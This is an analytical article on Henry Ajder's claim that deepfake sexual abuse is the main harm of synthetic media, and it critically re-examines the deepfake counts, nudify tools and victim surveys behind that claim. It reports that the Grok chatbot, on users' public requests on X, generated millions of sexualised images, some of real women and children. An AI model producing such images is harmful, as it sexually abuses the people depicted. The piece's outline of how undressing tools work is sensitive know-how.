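# Henry Ajder on deepfake sexual abuse as the main harm of synthetic media

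## Ajder's claim and the 2019 count behind it

A deepfake is an image, video or audio clip, made or altered with AI, that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not do or say. Synthetic media is the broader term for all AI-made images, video and audio. The word "deepfake" comes from the Reddit user u/deepfakes, who opened a forum of the same name on 2 November 2017. People there used deep-learning software to put the faces of famous women onto the bodies of performers in pornographic videos, a technique called the face-swap. Reddit removed the forum on 7 February 2018, but the code was already public. *The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019) dates the first website devoted to such videos to the same month.

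Henry Ajder is a British researcher who has tracked how deepfakes are used since early 2018. He argues that the largest real harm of synthetic media is the sexual abuse of women through fake images, and that politicians and the press give more attention to election disinformation.

Ajder calls this harm deepfake image abuse. In a 2021 interview with Jezebel, he objected that the established phrase, "deepfake pornography", implies consent, as ordinary pornography does, and so hides what he regards as a form of digital sexual harassment. His term covers face-swapped videos and photographs that software has altered to make a clothed woman look naked. These are one part of image-based sexual abuse, which also includes sharing, or threatening to share, real intimate pictures without consent. Ajder and his co-authors still used "deepfake pornography" in 2019, and that phrase fits what they counted,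 because a researcher can tell from a video that it is pornographic but not whether the woman in it agreed. Their published method has no step for checking consent, but since almost all the faces belonged to celebrities, it is safe to assume that they had not agreed.

Ajder studied philosophy at Warwick and Cambridge, specialising in perception, and then worked on the ethics of new technology at Nesta, a British innovation foundation. By 2019 he was head of communications and research analysis at Deeptrace, an Amsterdam company that built deepfake-detection software and later renamed itself Sensity. He therefore ran the company's publicity as well as leading the count. In 2022 Metaphysic, a company that makes realistic AI-generated likenesses for entertainment, described him as its head of policy and partnerships. The University of Cambridge's profile *Henry Ajder* lists Adobe, Meta and the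 UK government among the organisations he advises. According to *Henry Ajder*, a page by the speakers' agency JLA, he sits on the advisory council of Meta's Reality Labs division and advises Adobe on the Content Authenticity Initiative, which Adobe leads.

A company that sells detectors gains when customers fear that a fake will fool them, and the finding that most deepfakes are sexual does little to increase that fear. Qiwei, Santo and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that prominent forums for this material already label it as fake, so a tool that tells fake from real does not help the woman shown. In this respect, Ajder's central claim runs against the commercial interest of the firm that published it. His own interests fit better with his view that governments should not ban the underlying technology, because Metaphysic and Adobe both sell products built on it.

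### Three versions of one claim

The best-known version of the claim is from 2019, that 96% of deepfake videos online were pornographic. Speaking to Angler (2021) in *Henry Ajder*, Ajder estimated that 90% to 95% of malicious uses of synthetic media were still non-consensual image abuse. In the Jezebel interview of the same year, he said that millions of women were already being targeted and that politicians often treated them with less urgency than hypothetical dangers some years off.

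Claims about the share of videos, malicious uses or victims each need their own evidence because they count different things. Ajder's 2021 range probably came from another count of videos. New Zealand's Classification Office reports that Sensity found about 85,000 deepfake videos at the end of 2020 and classed 90% to 95% of them as non-consensual pornography. Ajder gave the same range but applied it to malicious uses, which also include cloned voices on phone calls and AI-generated faces on fake profiles. A count of videos leaves these out.

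There was still a good reason to change the denominator. By 2021, as Ajder told Angler, the number of novelty face-swap apps had exploded. Millions of harmless clips would lower the sexual share of all deepfakes even as the abuse grew. Ajder already favoured a narrower meaning in December 2019, when he said in an interview for the European Science-Media Hub, *A scientist's opinion*, that he typically used "deepfake" for the malicious use of synthetic media. He conceded that many people used it differently. His definition excludes responsible satire, which raises the sexual share of what remains. The 2019 count, however, included non-sexual videos whether or not anyone meant harm by them. In 2024 he told TechInformed, in *Evidence that deepfakes will swing vote is still lacking*, that there was no neat, universally agreed definition.

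There is less data on the complaint about neglect than on the complaint about harm, but Qiwei and colleagues provide some for technical research. They checked 39 highly cited papers from 2020 to 2025 on defences against deepfakes for any mention of sexual imagery. Thirty-four didn't mention it, five mentioned it in passing, and none presented a defence designed around it. The search terms made this result more likely, since every paper had to contain a word such as "detection", "forensics" or "watermark", which favours work on telling real from fake. Even so, the lack of any such defence is striking, given that deepfakes got their name from sexual abuse.

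### How Deeptrace counted

Ajder and colleagues collected their figures between 1 June and 31 July 2019, looking in three kinds of place.

The researchers searched for "deepfake" on the ten most visited mainstream pornography sites in a public traffic ranking, using each site's own search box, and counted the videos returned. One site had blocked the word, so they searched it by hand. They found sites dedicated to deepfakes by searching Google for phrases such as "deepfake porn website" and following links from forums where people made the videos. They looked for non-sexual deepfakes on YouTube, Vimeo, LiveLeak and Dailymotion. A keyword search on YouTube mostly returned videos of people talking about deepfakes, so there they counted videos from channels that published only or mostly deepfakes. They checked each of the non-sexual videos by eye.

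| Where | Videos | How the researchers found them |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated deepfake sites | 13,254 | Google searches and links from forums |
| Ten largest mainstream pornography sites | 802 | Each site's own search box |
| YouTube, Vimeo, LiveLeak, Dailymotion | 622 (by subtraction) | Dedicated channels on YouTube, keywords elsewhere |
| Total | 14,678 | |

The first two rows add up to 14,056 videos, or 95.8% of the total, which is the source of the 96% figure. The total was 84% higher than the 7,964 videos Deeptrace had counted in December 2018. The company called this an increase of almost 100%, which overstates the rise, and some of it may reflect better searching.

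To identify the people in the videos, the team scraped titles, views and likes from the five largest dedicated sites, leaving out two that may have held fakes made without AI. Some pages named the person shown. For the rest, the researchers used language software to extract names from the video titles, then corrected the results by hand. They looked up each name in Wikidata, the open database linked to Wikipedia, to get gender, nationality and profession. Deeptrace's chief executive, cited by VICE, said this part of the study covered 7,144 videos from the five sites and fewer than 500 from 14 YouTube channels.

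Every subject on the pornographic sites was a woman, 99% worked in entertainment, and a quarter were South Korean pop singers. The YouTube subjects were 61% male and included politicians and business owners. Four of the five sites published view counts, which totaled 134 million.

### How far the number can bend

When the study came out, Ajder acknowledged in IEEE Spectrum's *World's First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web* that the team had largely skipped the dark web and had not gone much beyond the English-speaking internet. Neither gap obviously inflates the result, since there could be abusive videos in both places. Two outside experts in the same article, Siwei Lyu and Siddharth Garg, thought the report was a good start but wanted universities, rather than a private company, to produce the next count, with peer review.

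The more serious gap is in the count of non-sexual deepfakes. The team searched for pornographic deepfakes on sites dedicated to them, but non-sexual ones were scattered across the web. The YouTube rule would leave out a one-off deepfake from a news outlet. That seems to exclude BuzzFeed's fake Barack Obama address of 2018, which the team describes as a famous early example. The sources also did not include Facebook, Instagram or Twitter.

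If the researchers found every sexual video and missed only non-sexual ones, there would have to be 14,056 non-sexual videos for the sexual share to fall to half. They found 622, so they would have to have missed about 13,400, or roughly 22 for every one they found. That is hard to believe of mid-2019, when most of the software still required programming skill and a powerful graphics card. The exact figure of 96% is much less certain. About 940 missed videos would be enough to bring it down to 90%, and that many could easily have been on platforms the researchers didn't search.

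Errors that inflated the count of sexual videos matter less. The 802 results from mainstream sites came from a search box, and no check by eye is mentioned, but without them the share is still 95.5%. The two sites with possible non-AI fakes are a bigger worry because their videos were included in the total. If the 7,144 videos that VICE reported were everything on the five sites in the closer analysis, the remaining dedicated sites held 6,110. Excluding all of those, which is far too harsh, still leaves a sexual share of 92.7%. The 96% figure is too precise to rely on, but "more than nine in ten" holds under most harsh assumptions as a description of the face-swap videos that an English speaker could find in 2019.

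The finding that the victims were entertainers is weaker because Wikidata lists well-known people. A private individual, meaning someone who is not a public figure, would usually have no entry, and a video of her might have no name in its title. Ajder and colleagues say they could name the person in almost every video they tracked, which suggests that few private individuals appeared on those five sites. But the sites drew their audience with famous names. Ajder said in the December 2019 interview that he had come across several private individuals among the victims, and that some forums and websites had pages dedicated to them.

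The figure of 100% women needs similar caution. Ajder told IEEE Spectrum that the team did not find a single pornographic deepfake of a man. The magazine attributed this partly to the forums around which the trade had grown, where users might not have welcomed a request for one. Men may still have been victims outside this market.

### Recounts and repetitions

The company Security Hero repeated the count in 2023, found 95,820 deepfake videos and classed 98% of them as pornographic. FactCheckNI's *Online safety in NI*, a fact-check from February 2026, notes that the two studies used similar methods. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because a second search of dedicated porn sites and selected channels will tend to miss the same kinds of videos as the first.

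Other counts disagree about how many deepfake videos exist. The campaign group My Image My Choice found more than 276,000 sexual deepfake videos on the most popular sites, with over 4.2 billion views, according to Biometric Update's *UK faces down threat of deepfakes that demean, defraud, disinform*. That is nearly three times Security Hero's total for deepfake videos of every kind. Growth may explain part of the gap, since the group also found that more of these videos were posted in 2023 than in all other years combined. The rest is presumably due to differences in which sites each team searched and how. Because the group counted only sexual videos, its figures can't be used to check what percentage of all deepfakes are sexual.

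People who quote the percentage rarely mention any of this. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a broad review of AI risks with contributors from many countries, repeats the 96% but misreports the YouTube figures next to it. It presents 81% entertainers and 12% politicians as shares of deepfake abuse aimed at women, but in the 2019 study those figures describe non-pornographic videos with mostly male subjects. FactCheckNI reprinted the passage a year later without correcting it.

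In the Northern Ireland Assembly debate of 26 January 2026 that FactCheckNI was looking into, two members cited the 98% figure. A third, Gerry Carroll, said that 96% of deepfakes were non-consensual pornography and that 99% of this material featured women. His pair of figures matches neither study, since the 2019 figures were 96% and 100% and the 2023 figures were 98% and 99%. *Deepfakes are dooming us*, a 2026 shado article that quotes the writer Laura Bates, includes the same pair with no date or source for the count. In both cases, "deepfake videos" has become "deepfakes". Ajder made the same mistake in 2021, when he told Jezebel that 96% of deepfakes were intimate image abuse. The mistake matters more now because a statistic about 14,678 videos, most of them face-swaps, is applied to deepfakes of every kind, including still images and cloned voices.

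### From videos to victims

Even a perfect count of videos would not measure harm, because it would give the same weight to a clip that nobody watched and to one that led to a woman losing her job. It would also be a poor guide to how many people suffered. Each of the ten women who appeared most often in the 2019 data was the subject of more than 100 videos. According to the report, the videos on the top four sites targeted hundreds of female celebrities, far fewer than the millions of women Ajder spoke of two years later.

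The share of deepfakes found to be sexual depends on what is counted. Tom's Guide's *Researchers tracked 821 deepfake attacks* reports a 2026 tally by the company Resemble AI in which 137 of 821 incidents, about one in six, involved non-consensual sexual imagery. Other figures come from surveys of what people have seen. CARE's *One in four unconcerned about non-consensual sexual deepfakes* (2025) describes a survey of 1,700 people, commissioned by the Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser, in which 21% of the deepfakes respondents had seen were sexual. In a poll by Ofcom, the British communications regulator, which Biometric Update also covers, one in seven adults who had seen a deepfake had seen a sexual one.

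These lower figures are compatible with Ajder's claim. A list of incidents can count an episode that produced thousands of images as a single entry, and a survey of viewers measures what the public comes across, while most of the abusive videos in the 2019 count were on specialist sites. A fake nude shared around one school may reach very few people and still do its victim great harm. But the lower figures do rule out reading 96% as the sexual share of deepfake harm, or of the deepfakes an ordinary person sees. In the Ofcom poll, 15% of the people who had seen a sexual deepfake said that it showed someone they knew, which is hard to reconcile with 99% of targets being entertainers.

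If the claim about millions of women is right, the evidence must come from material that Deeptrace left out of its total, above all still images of private individuals. Ajder was already describing such images in 2021, when he discussed a bot on the messaging app Telegram that stripped the clothes from photographs of ordinary women. Qiwei and colleagues cite estimates that users asked Grok, the AI system on Elon Musk's platform X, for 4.4 million images in one week around the start of 2026, and that more than 3 million of the results were sexualised, including at least 23,000 that showed children. Some of the sexualised images may not depict an identifiable person, so the number of victims is uncertain, but the 2019 count would have missed all of these images because it included only videos.

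## How undressing tools work and who they target

Almost everyone in the 2019 count was a celebrity, but two years later Ajder was talking about millions of ordinary women. His explanation is mostly technical. He told Jezebel that early tools required programming knowledge, good hardware and hundreds or even thousands of images of the target. An actress has thousands of photographs online, from every angle, while a classmate may have a dozen. As developers removed the technical requirements, more people could make the fakes, and more of the women in them were not famous.

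Ajder judges whether a new tool is a serious development by how realistic its output is, how much data the user must supply, how easy it is to use, and whom people use it against. Realism matters less than one might expect, because a crude fake can still humiliate a woman if it looks enough like her. Most of the change since 2017 has been in how much data the tools need and how easy they are to use.

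### From face-swaps to DeepNude

The first face-swap software was trained on many pictures of a target's face until it could redraw that face at different angles and with different expressions. It then drew her face over the performer's in each frame of a video. Anyone who wanted to target somebody new had to collect new pictures and repeat the training.

A nudify tool is an app, website or bot that turns a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude. It needs only one photo of a stranger and no further training. *Automating Image Abuse* (Ajder, Patrini and Cavalli, 2020) describes the method behind DeepNude, an early and notorious example. Its developers trained it once, on pictures of clothed and naked women. It used a generative adversarial network, a pair of programs in which one produces images and the other tries to distinguish them from real ones, so that the first gets better at faking.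 Later versions select the clothing in a photo, mark where parts of the body should be and paint in invented ones. The photo doesn't show the woman's body under her clothes, so the result is a guess based on pictures of other women.

DeepNude went online on 23 June 2019 as an app for Windows and Linux. It cost $50, according to the BBC's *App that can remove women's clothes from images shut down*. The owners took it offline five days later, after more than 500,000 people had visited the site and 95,000 had downloaded the software. They said that "the probability that people will misuse it is too high" and that they did not want to make money this way. Three weeks later, they sold the licence to an anonymous buyer for $30,000.

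The sale made little difference to how the software spread, because people had already begun copying it. The Telegram bot that Ajder discussed in 2021 probably ran on one of these copies. The bot launched on 11 July, eight days before the licence was sold.

### The Telegram bot

Ajder found the bot in 2020 and reported on it that October with two colleagues at Sensity, formerly called Deeptrace. Users sent it a photo in an ordinary chat window and got a fake nude back after a short wait. The processing ran on outside servers, so users needed only a phone. The basic service was free, and users could pay to remove the watermark and skip the queue.

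Ajder and colleagues examined the bot and seven Telegram channels connected to it. By the end of July 2020, users of the two most active channels had publicly shared 104,852 fake nudes, and the number had grown by 198% in three months. The report's summary gives this as approximately 104,852 women, while the main text more carefully uses the number of images as an estimate of the number of people. That estimate would be too high if many women appeared in more than one image. It also leaves out images that users kept or sent privately, which the investigators could not count, so they thought the true number was probably much higher.

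The figures on who the women were come from a poll in the bot's main channel, in which 70% of respondents said they used the bot to target private individuals and 16% said celebrities. The poll had been open since July 2019, before Ajder found the bot, and users chose whether to answer. Each respondent counted once, however many women he had targeted, so the 70% is a share of respondents, although the report's summary presents it as a share of targets.

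The images give the poll some support. Most original photos seemed to come from social media pages or private messages, and the investigators judged that most targets were private individuals. They also saw influencers, gaming streamers and celebrities, and a limited number of people who appeared to be under age. They published no count for this check, so it supports the claim that most targets were private individuals but does not confirm the 70% figure. In another poll, with more than 7,200 answers, 70% of users said they were in Russia or another former Soviet country, outside the mainly English-speaking internet that Deeptrace had searched in 2019.

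### One photo is enough

In 2021 Ajder found a website that made face-swapped pornographic videos almost as easy to create as fake nudes. The user uploaded one picture of a face and picked a clip from the site's library of pornography. Developers had trained the model in advance, so it did not need hundreds of images of each new face. The site presented itself as a way for people to put themselves into pornographic footage, which Ajder thought disingenuous because nothing stopped them from uploading a picture of someone else. He alerted the journalist Karen Hao, who described the site without naming it in *A horrifying new AI app swaps women into porn videos* (2021). The site went offline the next day.

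Today's image generators mostly use diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into a picture, step by step, guided by a text prompt, an existing photo or both. These models can also undress a person in a photo, place her in an invented scene or animate her in a short video. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) note in *From Celebrities to Anyone* that, according to earlier research, a personalised model of one woman required about 20 clear photos, while the undressing and video methods they observed needed only one photo.

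Commercial services hide even this machinery from the user. *New Study Examines Features and Policies for 29 AI 'Undressing' Apps* (Bernard, 2025) summarises research by Kaylee Williams, a doctoral candidate at Columbia Journalism School. She began with 101 candidate apps and excluded duplicates, defunct apps, apps in Russian and those that did not require users or subjects to be adults. She made the last exclusion for ethical and legal reasons, and it probably removed some of the worst apps. Of the 29 left, 26 had a free trial or a free tier.

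All 29 tools could produce sexual images of women, but only 12 could produce them of men. When a user submitted a photo of a man to one of the others, it returned a body with female sex characteristics. The Telegram bot had also worked only on women. The victims' gender therefore depends partly on how developers trained and sold these tools, as well as on what users wanted.

Nobody has a reliable count of nudify tools, partly because some are disguised. In *More Than 400 Apps and Domains Hid Abusive Deepfake Tools, Investigation Finds*, Patel (2026) reports that the disguises included pet portraits, language lessons and fitness features.

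### Whether the targets really changed

Ajder describes a shift in targets from celebrities in 2017 to everyday women by 2020, but part of this shift is a change in where researchers looked. The Telegram bot opened in July 2019, the same month Deeptrace finished its count, and the bot's operators began asking users about their targets on their channel that month. Some users were presumably undressing images of private individuals while the researchers were still collecting celebrity videos elsewhere.

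This is consistent with the technical explanation and may even support it. In the same summer, people were using a difficult tool to make videos of famous women, while an easy one was attracting people who wanted to make pictures of women they could find on social media.

Cui and colleagues studied a board on an anonymous forum where users request fake sexual images and others make them. Over 41 days in early 2026 they identified 24,105 such images and videos, of which 55.8% showed people who were not celebrities. They call this a significant shift from the 4.7% found in earlier research. The comparison is poor because the main marketplace in that research, the now closed MrDeepFakes, allowed only celebrities as targets, so the low figure is little evidence of whom people would have chosen without the rule. The 55.8% is also approximate, because the classifier that separated celebrities from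 everyone else agreed with human labels on 88 of 100 test images.

Of the sexual personalised models that users shared on the board, 98.6% targeted female celebrities. Makers train these models on a collection of photos of one person. Among videos on the board, which a user could make from one photo, 60.3% showed people who were not celebrities. One would expect this difference if a shortage of photos had been holding abusers back. It isn't proof, because a model of a famous woman also has a larger audience, so more people have a reason to share it.

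### Grok on X

At the end of 2025 this kind of abuse moved to a mainstream platform. Grok, which Musk's company xAI develops, has its own account on X, and users could reply to a woman's photo and ask Grok to undress her. Grok then posted the altered picture in the same public thread. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) points out that an abuser previously had to find a tool, obtain a photo, make the image in private and then distribute it somewhere else, while on X one public request did all of this.

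Interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found in their New York Times investigation, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million in the next nine.

Three groups estimated how many of the images were sexual. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) analyses a sample for AI Forensics, a European non-profit, and The Times made its own estimate. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, produced the largest figure. The Decoder reproduces its sample results in *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

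| Estimate | Images examined | What counted as sexualised | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 20,000, from 25 December to 1 January | A person in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini | 53% of images |
| The New York Times | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | An image of a woman that an AI model rated as sexual | At least 41%, or 1.8 million of 4.4 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000, from 29 December to 8 January | A man, woman or child in a sexual position or situation, in underwear, swimwear or similar, or with sexual fluids | 65%, or 3 million of 4.6 million |

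The estimates are closer than they appear from the totals. In the AI Forensics sample, 81% of the people in minimal attire appeared to be women, so about 43% of all images appeared to show women in minimal attire, close to the Times's 41%. The Center's share is higher at least partly because it included men and children and counted sexual poses as well as clothing. Its estimate of 23,000 images of children is much less certain than its overall total because it is extrapolated from 101 images in the sample.

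None of these figures is a count of deepfakes or of victims. The Center did not look at the prompts, so its total includes both altered photos of real people and pictures that Grok made from text alone, as Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* explains. The Center also did not say how many images lacked the subject's consent, according to AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026). Bouchaud's data suggest that few users were editing pictures of themselves, since 97.5% of replies that mentioned Grok came from someone other than the original poster. But that figure covers every kind of request, and only about a quarter of the mentions were requests for an image.

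Public figures appeared in 6% of the AI Forensics images, and about a third of the people the software recognised were political figures. If each appeared about equally often, politicians were in roughly 2% of the images. These percentages cover all the Grok images in the sample, sexualised or not, and the people recognised most often were Donald Trump, Musk and four footballers. Bouchaud inferred that most of the remaining images probably showed regular users or niche influencers. The software would have missed minor celebrities, and some of the people may not have existed, so the other 94% cannot all be private individuals. The Center's examples of women whom users sexualised included two politicians, Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister, and Kamala Harris, the former US vice-president.

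### After the restrictions

X limited image generation to paying users around 8 January and announced a block on putting real people into revealing clothing about a week later. By 13 and 14 January, fewer than 10% of the images AI Forensics sampled on X showed people in minimal attire, according to its *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026). Grok's separate website was still producing far more explicit material.

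Fontana and colleagues looked at what remained on X between 19 February and 27 March. Among 50,041 public conversations in which Grok made an image, they confirmed 1,526, or about 3%, in which a user explicitly asked for sexualised imagery of a real person and Grok produced it. This share is not comparable with the 65% from January, because the January estimates counted any picture that looked sexual, while this study also required an explicit request. The study also has no data from before the restrictions, so it cannot show whether abuse fell. Nine users accounted for a fifth of the confirmed cases.

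Content creators made up 25.1% of the targets in this study, celebrities 23.9%, private individuals 22.7% and politicians 5.3%, so the figures don't show that private individuals have replaced celebrities. About 81% of targets appeared to be women. The breakdown by role is unreliable because the AI model that assigned the labels was right only 52% of the time, mostly confusing private individuals, content creators and a category for everyone else. The human checkers often disagreed too. Fontana and colleagues consider their share of private individuals conservative, but labeling errors could have raised or lowered it. Public posts are also a poor place to find people who want a fake nude of someone they know and want to keep it secret from her.

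In June 2026, WIRED reviewed hundreds of public links to Grok's website and found dozens of highly sexualised images and videos of real women, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. Ajder told WIRED that Grok and X might have made some changes but "still have not done a sufficient job" of matching other mainstream tools. He advises Meta, which makes one of those tools, but WIRED's own tests support his claim. ChatGPT, Meta AI and Claude refused the magazine's prompts, while Google's Gemini refused one and produced an image for another. Researchers told WIRED that the filters xAI had added since January seemed to have reduced the undressing of real people.

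The women WIRED identified were celebrities and one politician, US congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Reporters can recognise a famous woman in an image from an anonymous link, but they would have no way to identify a user's colleague or former girlfriend. Grok's website also keeps images private unless the user shares them.

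## Harm to victims, compared with political deepfakes and fraud

In Ajder's view, even a crude fake can humiliate a woman, which separates sexual deepfakes from those used in politics and fraud. A cloned voice has to fool the person who sends the money, and a forged speech has to fool at least some voters, but a fake nude can hurt the woman in it even when every viewer knows it is fake. Mahr (2026) makes a similar argument in *Sexualized deepfakes as a socio-technical continuation of gendered power*, using the example of the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub. In 2018, people circulated a fabricated pornographic video of her in retaliation for her outspokenness. Few believed it, but she still received a torrent of sexual abuse and rape threats.

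In 2022 Ajder presented a BBC radio series on synthetic media, *The Future Will Be Synthesised*, which began with deepfake sexual abuse. In the episode *Private Pain* (BBC Radio 4), he interviewed Noelle Martin, who had discovered pornography with her face on the performers' bodies. The other two guests were journalists, so the episode relies on one victim's account. Rachel Cunliffe's New Statesman review, *The Future Will Be Synthesised* (2022), describes the years Martin has spent trying to get the material taken down. Cunliffe thought Ajder started with pornography rather than politics because it is harrowing to imagine someone using the technology on ordinary people. That explains why the story is powerful, but not whether this abuse does more harm than political deepfakes or fraud.

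### What victims describe

Flynn, Eaton and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 Australian victims, 11 of them women, and 10 perpetrators for *There is nothing fake about the harm*. The victims described anxiety, depression and shame, and one had begun drinking heavily. Kim (a pseudonym), who works with young people in a small community, gave up social media and became anxious about being in a room with other people. She had also received threats against herself and her mother.

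Some of the harms in these interviews depend on people believing the image, which complicates Ajder's point. Someone posted fake images of a woman, Taylor, on a page in her name on OnlyFans, a subscription site known for sexual content. One of her managers followed the page and assumed it was her sideline. Another woman, Stella, received the images from the man responsible, who insisted that they showed her and that nobody else would know either way. Flynn and colleagues see the burden of proving that an image is fake as a harm specific to deepfakes. A fake can do damage without convincing anyone, as Ajder says, but a convincing one adds the fear of losing work or not being believed.

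The researchers chose interviewees because they had experienced the abuse, so the interviews cannot show how common each effect is. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (Umbach, Henry and Beard, 2025) has a much larger sample of 16,693 adults in ten countries, but its figures on harm cover real images as well as fakes. Of the victims, 61.4% reported at least one harm, and about a third said their mental health had suffered. Women were 1.69 times as likely as men to report mental health harm, while men were more likely to say they were fine with what happened or found it funny.

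The survey also covers extortion, which nudify tools make possible without a real nude image. Of all respondents, 14.5% said someone had threatened to post, send or show a nude or sexual image of them, but the survey again does not separate real images from fakes.

Most of the victims in the survey knew the person responsible. Rodgers, in *The rise of AI 'porn'*, describes a British woman, Jodie, who found a Reddit user asking others to make pornographic fakes of her. She learned who he was because he had posted a photo that she had sent only to her best friend. He had also posted her location and targeted 14 other women.

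### How many people are affected

In 2021 Ajder spoke of millions of women, without giving a source. A year later, the BBC's summary of his programme put the figure at hundreds of thousands of people, most of them women, also without a source.

In mid-2023, Umbach and colleagues asked adults whether, since they turned 18, anyone had created an image without their permission that digitally altered their face or body to show them in a nude or sexual way. The 8% who said yes may include people whose images were edited in Photoshop years ago, since the question did not mention AI. An earlier study that asked specifically about deepfakes found 1.2%, and Flynn and colleagues cite estimates for adults from 1.8% to 14.1%.

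Even the low figures would support Ajder's "millions". The ten countries in the survey have more than 250 million adult women, and 1% of that is 2.5 million. This estimate could be too high, because when so few people say yes, a small number of careless answers can make up much of the total. But the survey also misses the many victims who never find out that an image exists.

The survey gives less support to the idea that almost all victims are women. In it, 9.4% of men reported an altered image, compared with 6.6% of women. Some of these images were probably jokes between friends, which would fit with men's milder reactions, but Umbach and colleagues did not report reactions to altered images separately. Even so, the result suggests that counts from websites and forums may have missed men who were targeted in private.

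Recent surveys on young people appear in *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), by the American child-protection non-profit Thorn, and *Teens in the AI Era* (2026), by the American non-profit Common Sense Media. UNICEF, the UN children's agency, gives results from household surveys in *'Deepfake abuse is abuse'* (2026).

| Survey | Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorn | 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 in the US | Being the victim of a deepfake nude | 6% |
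| Common Sense Media | 1,314 people aged 13 to 17 in the US | Having seen AI-made sexual content of themselves | About 5% |
| UNICEF | About 11,000 internet users aged 12 to 17 in 11 countries | Someone turning their image into a sexual deepfake in the past year | Up to 4%, depending on the country |

The Common Sense Media figure is calculated from the answers of only the 586 teenagers who had seen AI-made sexual content. Of these, 11% or 12% had seen themselves in it. Some of them may have made the picture themselves, since 8% of all the teenagers surveyed said they had created such content.

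These similar results suggest that roughly one teenager in twenty is affected, but another survey that Flynn and colleagues cite found 36.3% among people aged 13 to 17. Differences in sampling and wording probably explain most of the gap. There is also no good measure of growth. The Next Web's *UNICEF study finds 60% of online child sexual abuse happens on social media* reports an estimated 1.1 million affected children in nine countries, and notes that UNICEF did not ask about AI images in its earlier round of surveys.

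The psychological effects on these children are harder to isolate. UNICEF Innocenti's *Through Children's Eyes* (2026) reports that children who had suffered any sexual abuse involving digital technology were four times as likely as their peers to have suicidal thoughts or behaviours. This category of abuse includes far more than deepfakes, and the finding is a correlation.

Fear of the abuse also changes the behaviour of people who have not been targeted. In the Common Sense Media survey, 67% of teenagers were at least somewhat worried about appearing in a deepfake without their consent. Of those who were worried, 23% posted pictures of themselves less often and 9% had deleted social media accounts.

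### Gabon, Malaysia and the liar's dividend

In 2019 Ajder and his co-authors took political deepfakes more seriously than one might expect from the famous percentage. They described two "landmark cases", from Gabon and Malaysia, on which Deeptrace had given technical advice. In the foreword, the company's chief executive, Giorgio Patrini, called them possibly the most powerful signs that deepfakes were already destabilising politics.

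Ali Bongo, the president of Gabon, had been out of public view for months when his government released a video of him giving a New Year's address. He looked odd in it, and many people on social media, including the politician Bruno Moubamba, said it was a deepfake made to hide his illness or death. A week later, soldiers attempted a coup and cited his appearance in the video as proof that something was wrong with him. Forensic analysts found no sign of manipulation, and the government said Bongo had suffered a stroke.

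In June 2019, a video appeared in Malaysia that seemed to show the economy minister, Azmin Ali, having sex with a male aide to a rival minister. Sex between men is illegal there. The aide said the video was real, while Azmin and his supporters, including the prime minister, called it a deepfake made to destroy his career. International experts found no signs of manipulation in this video either.

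Both cases are evidence of the harm suspicion can do once people know deepfakes exist, but neither is good evidence of a deepfake deceiving the public. The liar's dividend is the advantage a person gains by dismissing real footage as fake. If the Malaysian video was real, Azmin's defence is a clear example. Gabon fits less well, because the people who doubted the video may have been sincere, and they were right that the president was ill. It is also hard to say how much the video influenced soldiers who may have wanted a coup anyway.

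By 2021 Ajder was drawing the contrast more sharply, telling Jezebel that he knew of no significant case in which a realistic fake video had done what the headlines predicted. He thought the biggest effect on democratic politics had come from people in countries such as Gabon and Myanmar dismissing real videos. Mahr cites media analyses from 2020 and 2021 that lend some support to Ajder's complaint that hypothetical dangers were treated more urgently than existing victims. They found that news coverage often put misinformation ahead of sexual abuse. Some people also remain indifferent to the abuse. Turner's *One in Four See No Issue with Sexual Deepfakes, Police Survey Finds* reports that in the British police-commissioned survey of 1,700 people, one in four saw nothing wrong with making and sharing sexual deepfakes without consent, or felt neutral about it.

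Ajder also addressed the political danger, devoting a whole episode of his 2022 BBC Radio 4 series, *Threat to Democracy?*, to the liar's dividend, defamation and fraud.

### Political deepfakes since 2024

Until 2024, Ajder had always said that political deepfakes were nowhere near the scale or effectiveness needed for a massive impact. That year, in a podcast interview, *Does AI-generated Perfection Detach Us from Reality, Life & Human Connection?*, he said that they now matched some of the fears of five or six years earlier. He was now worried about them, and how well they would work was still an open question.

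Ajder told TechInformed that no study had shown that an inflammatory deepfake had made a politician lose a seat. He thought one of the more damaging recent fakes was an audio clip in which London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, seemed to call for pro-Palestinian marches on Remembrance Day. Fake audio is harder for people to judge than video, and supposedly leaked recordings are harder for journalists to verify. Ajder still doubted that the clip would have affected the mayoral election, because it appealed to people who already believed such things about Khan. But he thought Khan was right to be concerned about it. Khan had feared that the clip would set off violence, which could have happened even if it changed no votes.

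The lack of studies is weak evidence that deepfakes have no effect. To show that a clip changed an election result, researchers would have to separate its influence from everything else in the campaign. In December 2024, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan instead examined the purpose of 78 political deepfakes from that year's elections. Half had no deceptive purpose, and they judged that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. These findings reduce the harm attributable to AI, but they don't measure how many voters the fakes misled.

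A more recent case shows how the scale has changed. In *Stolen Faces*, Ben Steel and colleagues (2026) identified 293 TikTok and Instagram accounts that took footage of real influencers, redrew their lips and gave them AI voices reading political scripts. Between 7 August and 4 November 2026, the accounts posted 3,201 videos, which had 22.1 million plays. In one case the operators altered a clip of an American woman talking about dating so that she discussed tariffs and Alberta's referendum. The most popular story, an invented 48-hour ultimatum from Donald Trump, had 5.1 million plays. TikTok had labelled only 4% of the videos that used real creators' footage as AI-generated.

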